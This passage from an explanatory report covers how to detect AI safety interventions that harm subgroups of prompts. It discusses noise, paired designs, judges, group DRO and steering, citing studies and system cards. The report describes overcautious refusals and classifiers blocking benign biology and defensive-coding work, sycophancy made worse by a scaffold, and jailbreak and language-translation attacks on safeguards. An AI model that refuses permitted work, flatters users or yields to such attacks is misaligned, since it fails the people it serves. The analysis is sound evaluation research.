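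A model's refusals can vary between runs even without an intervention. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, across four settings of temperature, which controls how random the responses are. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

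Setting the temperature to zero makes labels change less often between runs, but across five runs at zero, the label still changed for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent judging. If the model's users get responses at a higher temperature, a test at zero may also miss real failures, because a prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in ten for users may look safe in the test.

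The noise is also concentrated in certain topics, so it can look like harm to a subgroup. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that measure, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A developer who listed the prompts that got worse after an intervention with no real effect might find many copyright requests and conclude that the intervention had harmed them, even though about as many would be among the prompts that improved.

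### Repeated runs and fresh runs

Consider another invented benchmark of 1,000 prompts, in which the intervention harms 50.

| | Unaffected prompts | Harmed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 950 | 50 |
| Safe without the intervention | 90% | 90% |
| Safe with the intervention | 90% | 40% |
| Appear worse after one run per arm | 86 | 27 |
| Appear better after one run per arm | 86 | 2 |

About three quarters of the prompts that appear worse are unaffected, and the single run misses almost half of the harmed prompts. It also greatly overstates the size of the harm. Every prompt that appears worse went from safe to unsafe, which looks like a drop of 100 points, but if the developer ran those prompts again, their average drop would be about 12 points.

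With ten runs per arm, the developer could flag prompts whose safe rate falls by at least 30 points. That rule would catch about 46 of the 50 harmed prompts and about 28 unaffected ones. Applying the same rule to ten fresh runs of those 74 prompts would leave about 42 harmed prompts and one unaffected one. As in honest splitting, the fresh runs also give a fair estimate of the harm to the 74 prompts.

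A useful check is to compare two sets of runs from the same unmodified model. Any prompts that score worse in the second set show how much apparent harm comes from chance and inconsistent judging.

To decide whether a model usually refuses a prompt, Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Measuring a change in the refusal rate takes more runs. A developer would need about 32 runs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 60% on a single prompt. For most purposes, pooling similar prompts takes fewer runs.

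### Regression on the differences

Pooling paired data is simple. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the average outcome without the intervention from the average outcome with it and regresses the difference $D_i$ on the prompt's traits:

$$D_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 X_i + u_i$$

In the test set with two languages, $\gamma_0$ is the ten-point gain in English and $\gamma_1$ is −40, the same interaction that a regression with a product term estimates. The baseline gap between the languages cancels because each prompt is compared with itself.

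Psychologists use this method when they test the same people under two conditions. In *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance*, people did sums with and without a task that occupied their working memory. The task tended to cause more extra errors in people with weaker basic arithmetic skill (r = −0.37). Montoya (2018), in *Moderation analysis in two-instance repeated measures designs*, extends the method to several traits and shows how to combine it with Johnson and Neyman's method for finding the trait values at which an effect becomes statistically significant.

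The precision of the average difference depends on both the number of prompts and the number of runs. Suppose there are $N$ prompts with $K$ runs in each arm, a safe rate of about $s$, and true effects that vary between prompts with a standard deviation of $\sigma_\tau$. The standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_\tau^2 + \frac{2s(1-s)}{K}\right)}$$

With 100 prompts, a safe rate of 90% and a $\sigma_\tau$ of 15 points, the standard error is 4.5 points with one run per arm and 2.0 points with ten. More runs cannot reduce it below 1.5 points. Wang calls the part that more runs can remove "prediction noise" and the rest "data noise".

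Wang measured both kinds of noise on tests of coding, mathematics and other skills, and prediction noise was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if the analyst ignores the pairing and runs each problem once, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Versions of a model from before and after a safety intervention should be more alike than two separate models, so the reduction could be larger, but Wang did not test safety benchmarks.

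The developer can also search many traits at once by fitting ordinary decision trees or a random forest to the differences. The developer needs a causal forest when each case has an outcome in only one arm, as in a live test where each user sees either the old system prompt or the new one. In such a test, the developer can again only bound the fraction harmed.

Live tests are still worthwhile because people react to the model. When the model refuses a request, the user may rephrase it or give up. A developer can replay the opening message of a recorded conversation through both versions, but the user's later messages depend on the answer they received.

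### A large paired study

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, shows what a paired design can reveal and where it can go wrong. The study tested scaffolds, which are programs that put a model's work through extra steps. A scaffold is not a safety intervention, but the same design would suit one. Gringras ran 2,617 test items through six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in four configurations:

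- Direct use, with no scaffold.
- ReAct, in which the model reasons in a loop before it answers.
- A multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the task into smaller questions, answers them separately and combines the results.

This gave 62,808 scored responses. The items covered social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy.

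Gringras preregistered the study, putting the hypotheses and analysis plan on public record before collecting data. In a search for harm, this prevents a researcher from presenting an unexpected result as a prediction. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's summary of the study, reports that three of five directional predictions failed.

The plan included equivalence tests because a non-significant result does not show that a change is harmless. In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a margin, here two percentage points either way, and accepts the change as harmless only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. The multi-agent scaffold passed, with a change of −0.6 points in the share of safe responses. ReAct lowered that share by 0.7 points. The drop was statistically significant, but its confidence interval also lay within the margin, so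 the loss was probably real and too small to matter by the study's standard.

Map-reduce lowered the safe share by 7.3 points. Gringras also expresses this as a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{\text{safe rate without} - \text{safe rate with}} = \frac{1}{0.073} \approx 14$$

On average, map-reduce produced one extra unsafe response for every 14 queries, a number needed to harm of 14. This figure is easy to understand, but it comes from an average effect, so it can also hide harm to subgroups. The number needed to harm was 5 for truthfulness and 12 for social bias, while over-refusal and sycophancy improved. In the invented two-language test set, the average improves, so there is no overall number needed to harm, but the intervention causes one extra unsafe response for every 3.3 prompts in the second language.

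Sycophancy provides the clearest case of effects that cancel out. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user's stated opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.6% | 45.8% | +3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 19.0% | +13.0 |
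| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All six | 29.2% | 31.8% | +2.5 |

A company that chose map-reduce for its average effect would make Opus much more sycophantic. Gemini's figures are unreliable because the scoring program could not read 70.5% of Gemini's answers and counted them as sycophantic.

Gringras then looked for an explanation in the smaller questions that map-reduce generates. In 1,023 cases, these questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. The response became sycophantic in 161 of those cases and stopped being sycophantic in 106. In the other 1,977 cases, 195 responses became sycophantic and 326 stopped. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so both imbalances are evidence of real effects.

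However, the 1,023 cases are not a harmed stratum, because the scaffold determined which questions repeated the user's views. To find one, a developer would have to group inputs by something known before applying the scaffold, such as how prominently the original prompt states those views.

Gringras ran each item only once per model and configuration, and 14.7% of the paired comparisons showed a change. On a control test of factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed the result for 30.9% of items, but the net change was less than one point. Those changes could be noise, or real harms and benefits that cancelled out. A second set of direct runs would have helped to tell these apart.

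### When the test changes instead of the model

Much of the 7.3-point loss came from the format of the questions. Most of the items were multiple choice, but map-reduce included the answer options in at most 4% of its smaller questions, so the model worked without them and then had to choose one at the end. When Gringras included the options, the four models with losses large enough to measure recovered 40% to 89% of what they had lost.

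How much real harm remains is uncertain. With the options restored, GPT-5.2 still scored 8.7 points lower than in direct use. But in a separate experiment with 220 items, Gringras reports that map-reduce made almost no difference when the format stayed the same. The two results are hard to reconcile, and both come from a small part of the test set.

Question format can affect measured safety even without a scaffold. Five models gave safe answers to 83.0% of the social-bias questions when they had to pick an option and 99.2% when they could answer freely, mostly because they could then explain that the question did not give enough information. An intervention that changes how a model handles answer options could therefore appear to cause harm on every topic that the benchmark tests with multiple choice.

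The program that reads the answers can also make an intervention look harmful. ReAct seemed to lower Gemini's safety on the multiple-choice tests by 7.0 points, but the share of answers the program could not read had risen from 3.7% to 11.9%. Without those answers, Gemini was 0.1 points safer with ReAct. A developer should report both figures, because an unreadable answer may be a real failure for a user, and excluding such answers selects cases by something the intervention changed.

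The choice of automated judge can also distort the measured harm. Gringras scored the same 168 responses in two ways. Map-reduce appeared to raise over-refusal by 32.1 points when a keyword search scored the responses, but by 1.2 points when a language model did. The keyword search had misclassified long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a judge making the opposite mistake. They fine-tuned small models on harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 safety questions from four benchmarks. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no tasks replied with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The models had lost the ability to answer, which is a different problem from giving dangerous help.

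A paired design protects against some judging errors. Suppose a judge marks a share $a$ of safe responses as unsafe and a share $b$ of unsafe responses as safe. If those shares are the same in both arms, the measured effect is

$$(1 - a - b)\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect. With both error rates at 10%, a real loss of 30 points appears as 24. The judge understates the harm but does not reverse it. The danger comes when an intervention changes the style of the responses and the error rate changes with it. If $a$ rises from 2% to 12%, a stratum with 90% safe responses in both arms will appear to lose 9 points. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of responses from each arm in every important stratum, without knowing which arm they came from.

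Gringras built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested and had the highest overall safety score. The main conclusions held without Opus, but small design choices may still have favoured it.

### A protocol

A developer could combine these safeguards as follows.

1. **Fix the strata in advance.** Name the kinds of prompt that the intervention might plausibly harm, such as harmless requests that sound dangerous, disguised harmful requests and each supported language. Define them by traits of the prompt, and write enough prompts for each.
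2. **Set a margin for each stratum.** Decide on the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results. It should be smaller where a failure would do more damage. With ten runs per arm and the same assumptions as in the earlier example, ruling out a loss of 5 points takes about 100 prompts, and ruling out a loss of 2 points takes about 625.
3. **Run every prompt repeatedly in both arms.** Use the temperature and answer format that users will get, and hide from the judge which arm each response came from. Add a second set of baseline runs to measure the noise.
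4. **Test the named strata.** A stratum is harmed if the whole confidence interval for its effect is below zero, after a correction for the number of strata. It passes if the whole interval is above the acceptable loss. A small but real loss can meet both conditions. If an interval meets neither, the developer needs more data and should not treat the stratum as safe.
5. **Search for strata that nobody named.** Fit a regression or a forest to the differences on one part of the prompts, and treat whatever it finds as a hypothesis.
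6. **Confirm the findings on new prompts.** Fresh runs of the old prompts can show only that the intervention harms those particular prompts. To show that it harms a kind of prompt, the developer must write a description of the suspected stratum, collect new prompts that fit it and repeat the comparison, preferably with a second judge and a second answer format.

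## What should follow when a subgroup is harmed?

A developer who finds that a safety intervention harms a subgroup can release it anyway, withhold it, apply it only to the inputs it helps, or retrain the model to remove the harm. The FDA chose the third option with prasugrel, which stayed on the market with a warning against giving it to anyone who had had a stroke. Each option leaves someone worse off than they would be under another, so the developer needs a rule for weighing one group's gain against another's loss.

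### Three decision rules

Suppose 80% of the requests a model receives are in English, 10% in Portuguese and 10% in Hindi. A developer has tested three ways of fine-tuning the model. The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses in each language, using invented figures.

| Option | English | Portuguese | Hindi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80% | 90% | 60% | 79.0% |
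| Strong fine-tuning | 92% | 78% | 62% | 87.6% |
| Mild fine-tuning | 88% | 89% | 61% | 85.4% |
| Worst-group fine-tuning | 82% | 84% | 78% | 81.8% |

A developer who wants the highest average will choose strong fine-tuning and accept a 12-point loss in Portuguese. One who judges each option by its worst-performing language will choose worst-group fine-tuning, because no language falls below 78%. One who wants the highest average without any language losing more than two points will choose mild fine-tuning.

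The worst-stratum rule compares the languages' final scores and ignores where each one started. It therefore corrects a level disparity but does not prevent harm, since Portuguese still loses six points. Only the limit on losses protects Portuguese speakers, but it does little for Hindi speakers, who remain badly served.

That limit reduces the total number of acceptable responses. Per 1,000 requests, mild fine-tuning gives 11 more acceptable responses in Portuguese than strong fine-tuning does, but 33 fewer in the other two languages. Choosing mild fine-tuning makes sense only if a loss to Portuguese speakers counts at least three times as much as an equal gain to speakers of the other two languages.

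Researchers already use limits of this kind to tune steering. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used the smallest steering strength that made a model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below a threshold. The threshold limits refusals of harmless prompts overall, but not on any particular topic.

### The case for the average

If an intervention applies to everyone, its average effect over real traffic measures the total good it does. Strong fine-tuning produces 86 more acceptable responses per 1,000 requests than no intervention. A developer who withholds it to protect Portuguese speakers gives worse answers to the users it would have helped. Their losses are just as real, although they are harder to identify than the Portuguese speakers.

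The average is also easier to defend when the subgroups are topics, because one person asks about many topics. A user who gets a worse answer about medication this week may get better answers about several other subjects. This doesn't hold for languages. If an intervention makes answers in Portuguese worse, someone who writes only in Portuguese is affected on every request.

Estimates for small strata are also noisy. Suppose an intervention truly improves results by 3 points in each of 20 strata, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. The worst stratum will typically appear to lose about 2.6 points. A developer who rejected any intervention with an apparent loss of more than 2 points in any stratum would reject this one about 62% of the time, although it harms no stratum. A developer who sets a limit on losses therefore needs enough data in each stratum to tell a real loss from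 chance.

### When the average misleads

A developer can give the most damaging errors more weight, but the result is still an average and does not settle who should bear the losses. In the example, Hindi speakers start 20 points behind English speakers. A developer might reasonably give their losses extra weight because they already get fewer good answers and may have fewer other tools to turn to. An evaluation can't determine how much extra weight to give, because that is a moral judgement.

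Relying on the average is a more serious problem when misuse is deliberate, because attackers choose their own stratum. Suppose the scores in the table measured how often the model handled harmful requests safely. With strong fine-tuning, attacks would succeed 12.4% of the time at the existing mix of languages, but 38% of the time once attackers learned to translate their requests into Hindi. Worst-group fine-tuning would limit them to 22%, making it the best defence even though it has the smallest average gain.

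OpenAI uses a worst-case measure for this reason when it tests GPT-6 Astra against attackers who adapt over a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. If it had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, it would resist all of 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time.

For harmful requests, the worst stratum is a better guide than the average because attackers will look for a weakness. Nobody gains by seeking out topics on which a model wrongly refuses harmless questions, so for harmless questions it is more sensible to use an average with a limit on the loss in each stratum.

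### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it can neglect a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

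where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\hat P_g$ is the training data from group $g$, and $\ell$ measures the error on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. Each training example needs a group label, but the finished model does not need labels for new inputs.

Changing the objective alone was not enough. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so even the worst group has almost no training error left to reduce. On CelebA, the hair-colour task, the worst group's test accuracy was 41.1% with either objective. Group DRO worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or strongly penalised large weights, both of which prevent a perfect fit.

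The table compares ordinary training with group DRO stopped early.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% → 93.2% | 60.0% → 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% → 91.8% | 41.1% → 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% → 81.4% | 65.7% → 77.7% |

The worst groups gained 12 to 47 points, and the averages fell by 1 to 4. Falls of that size can affect many people. Blond men, the smallest group in CelebA, make up 0.85% of the training photographs. If they were also the worst group and the test photographs had the same mix, group DRO would correct about 40 errors on blond men and add about 340 on everyone else in every 10,000 photographs.

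Group DRO has the same limitation as the worst-stratum rule, because it targets the group with the largest error whether or not an intervention caused it. To target harm, a developer could compare each group's error with its error under the original model, $\theta_0$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \big[L_g(\theta) - L_g(\theta_0)\big]$$

Here $L_g$ is the average error in group $g$. In the three-language example, this objective would lead us to choose no intervention, since every kind of fine-tuning harms Portuguese speakers at least a little. If we allow each group a small loss, a slight harm to one group no longer rules out an intervention.

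The need for labels also limits both objectives. Software can easily label the language of a prompt, but deciding whether a request only sounds dangerous takes careful judgement. Small groups are also hard to learn from. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and in one model trained with group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest.

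These experiments used image classifiers and an early language model, so they do not show how well group DRO would work in safety fine-tuning. A simpler alternative is to add training examples for the group that needs help, like the targeted preference training that Brito and colleagues used against hateful requests.

### Applying an intervention only where it helps

In the three-language example, the developer could use strong fine-tuning for English and Hindi and keep the original model for Portuguese. The average would rise to 88.8%, higher than with any option in the table, and no language would do worse than with the original model.

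That result assumes that the system always recognises the language. Suppose it sends the same share of prompts in every language to the wrong version of the model. Once that share exceeds about 11%, the average is lower than if everyone had the strongly fine-tuned model, mainly because many English prompts no longer get that model's benefit. Language-detection software should easily do better than that. Exempting harmless requests that sound dangerous is much harder, because the system must tell them from harmful ones, which the model was already failing to do.

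Steering can also depend on the input. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra*, propose a method called CAM-Steer, which first estimates what kinds of harm a prompt involves. They scale the activation at the end of the prompt to a length of 1, giving $z$, and compare it with average activations for unsafe prompts ($u_k$) and safe prompts ($s_k$) in each harm category $k$. The risk score is

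$$w_k = \text{clip}\left(\frac{z \cdot u_k - z \cdot s_k - \alpha_k}{\beta_k},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

where "clip" keeps the score between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha_k$ so that about 5% of safe prompts would score above zero, and $\beta_k$ so that about half of the unsafe prompts would score 1. CAM-Steer then combines the categories' safety directions in proportion to their scores and rotates the activation towards the result. Higher scores produce a larger rotation, and if every score is zero, the activation does not change.

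Wang and colleagues compared CAM-Steer with nine other steering methods on three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They used 200 harmful prompts from each of seven categories, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that were safe, and the last row shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts it handled properly.

| Category | No steering | Fixed vector | SafeSteer | K-Steering | CAM-Steer |
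|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 71.5% | 79.0% | 91.0% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Drugs | 60.5% | 85.0% | 71.5% | 72.5% | 93.0% |
| Financial crime | 62.5% | 86.5% | 79.0% | 74.5% | 91.0% |
| Privacy | 77.0% | 94.0% | 90.5% | 76.5% | 92.0% |
| Self-harm | 86.5% | 89.5% | 89.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% |
| Sexual content | 88.5% | 90.5% | 75.5% | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| Violence | 60.5% | 85.5% | 76.0% | 80.5% | 87.5% |
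| Average | 72.4% | 87.1% | 81.8% | 77.7% | 92.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.5% | 85.0% | 94.5% | 87.0% | 96.0% |

SafeSteer, which uses a separate direction for each category, raised the average by 9.4 points but made responses about sexual content 13 points less safe. K-Steering, which uses a classifier to guide the changes, raised the average by 5.3 points but lowered safety on self-harm by 16.5 points. Both losses are more than three standard errors from zero. The fixed vector improved every harmful category, but 19 more of the 200 harmless requests went wrong.

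Such losses were common but mostly small. The nine other methods raised the average in 22 of 27 combinations of method and model, but at least one category got worse in 12 of those 22. Apart from the two large losses on Llama, no loss exceeded 3.5 points, so many may be noise. CAM-Steer raised the average in all three models, by 3.1 to 20.3 points. It lowered safety in one of 21 combinations of model and category, by one response out of 200.

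An intervention can fail even when it has the correct category. Wang and colleagues gave SafeSteer the true category of every prompt, so recognition errors cannot explain its loss on sexual content. SafeSteer also did poorly on prompts that combined several kinds of harm, lowering Llama's share of safe responses from 76.1% to 72.5%. On the same prompts, CAM-Steer raised the share to 87.7%, while CAST, which uses the activations to determine when to apply a refusal direction, lowered it to 58.9%.

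CAM-Steer is far from perfect at recognising harm categories. Averaged over the models, the AUC for telling prompts in one category from other prompts ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with equal false-positive and false-negative rates would misclassify 23% to 33% of prompts. CAM-Steer may tolerate such errors because it blends several directions, all of which point towards safer responses. Mistaking a harmless prompt for a harmful one could do more damage. Steering switched on for 16% of ordinary test inputs in Gemma-2-9B, 4% in Llama and none in Qwen3-8B, although in Gemma it was usually too weak to lower the model's scores.

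How Wang and colleagues tuned the methods could also have allowed harm to a subgroup. They chose the settings with the highest average safety on harmful prompts and used safety in the worst category only to break ties. They did not use harmless prompts to choose the settings, which may help explain why the fixed vector caused so many refusals.

Jailbreaks remain a risk even for methods that adapt to the input. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the refusal-steering method from *AlphaSteer* (2025) raised Qwen3-8B's rate of safe responses to the seven categories from 86.4% to 89.7%, but lowered its rate on a separate jailbreak test from 76.1% to 62.1%. CAM-Steer raised the jailbreak rate to 82.0%, but it used directions built from examples of the same seven families of attack, so it might be less effective against a new kind.

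Input-dependent steering can also reduce unwanted refusals when the goal is not safety. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that two fixed-direction methods for steering models towards truthful answers made the models refuse to answer. Choosing the direction closest to each input's activation avoided these refusals.

### Reporting and release decisions in 2026

Developers already apply some safeguards selectively. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high-risk, and to follow stricter rules when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. A wrong age prediction can subject an adult to the stricter rules or leave a teenager without them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model, a public one with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and another that organisations doing beneficial work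 in those fields can apply to use. Verification reduces guesswork, but researchers without a qualifying organisation may still face needless refusals.

A developer can also narrow a safeguard after release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also serve harmful ends.

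Sometimes a developer knowingly accepts harm to a subgroup. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that its cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some benign requests because a more capable model needs a wider safety margin. The card reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5 does. Security workers lose some help with benign work so that attackers get less help, which is defensible if the attacks would be severe enough.

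The same card shows how an overall rate can hide a large loss in one area. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to harmful requests 1.67 percentage points less often than Opus 5 overall. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal substances. If the 16 policy areas were equal in size, Fable 5.1's rate in that area would be at least 13 points lower than Opus 5's. However, the grading was strict, and many of the responses marked as failures discouraged drug use.

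Anthropic reports separate results for some subjects, including child safety. In long conversations on that subject, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time without a system prompt and 100% of the time with the claude.ai system prompt. A fix in the claude.ai prompt does not automatically reach people who use the model through another company's product, so those products need their own safeguards.

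OpenAI reports scores by safety category and six scores for users under 18. It found that Astra did as well as its predecessor or better across its safety evaluations, and it dismissed a decline on hateful requests containing images as not statistically significant. The lack of statistical significance does not rule out a real decline. The two models also differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which safety intervention helped or harmed a category.

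The release rules in these two cards address other risks. Anthropic's thresholds concern catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and OpenAI's blocking evaluations test whether a model is aligned before staff can use it widely. Neither sets a maximum loss for a language or an ordinary topic. Anthropic could set such a limit in advance without a new benchmark, because its tests already cover many languages and policy areas. It could also publish the results for each.
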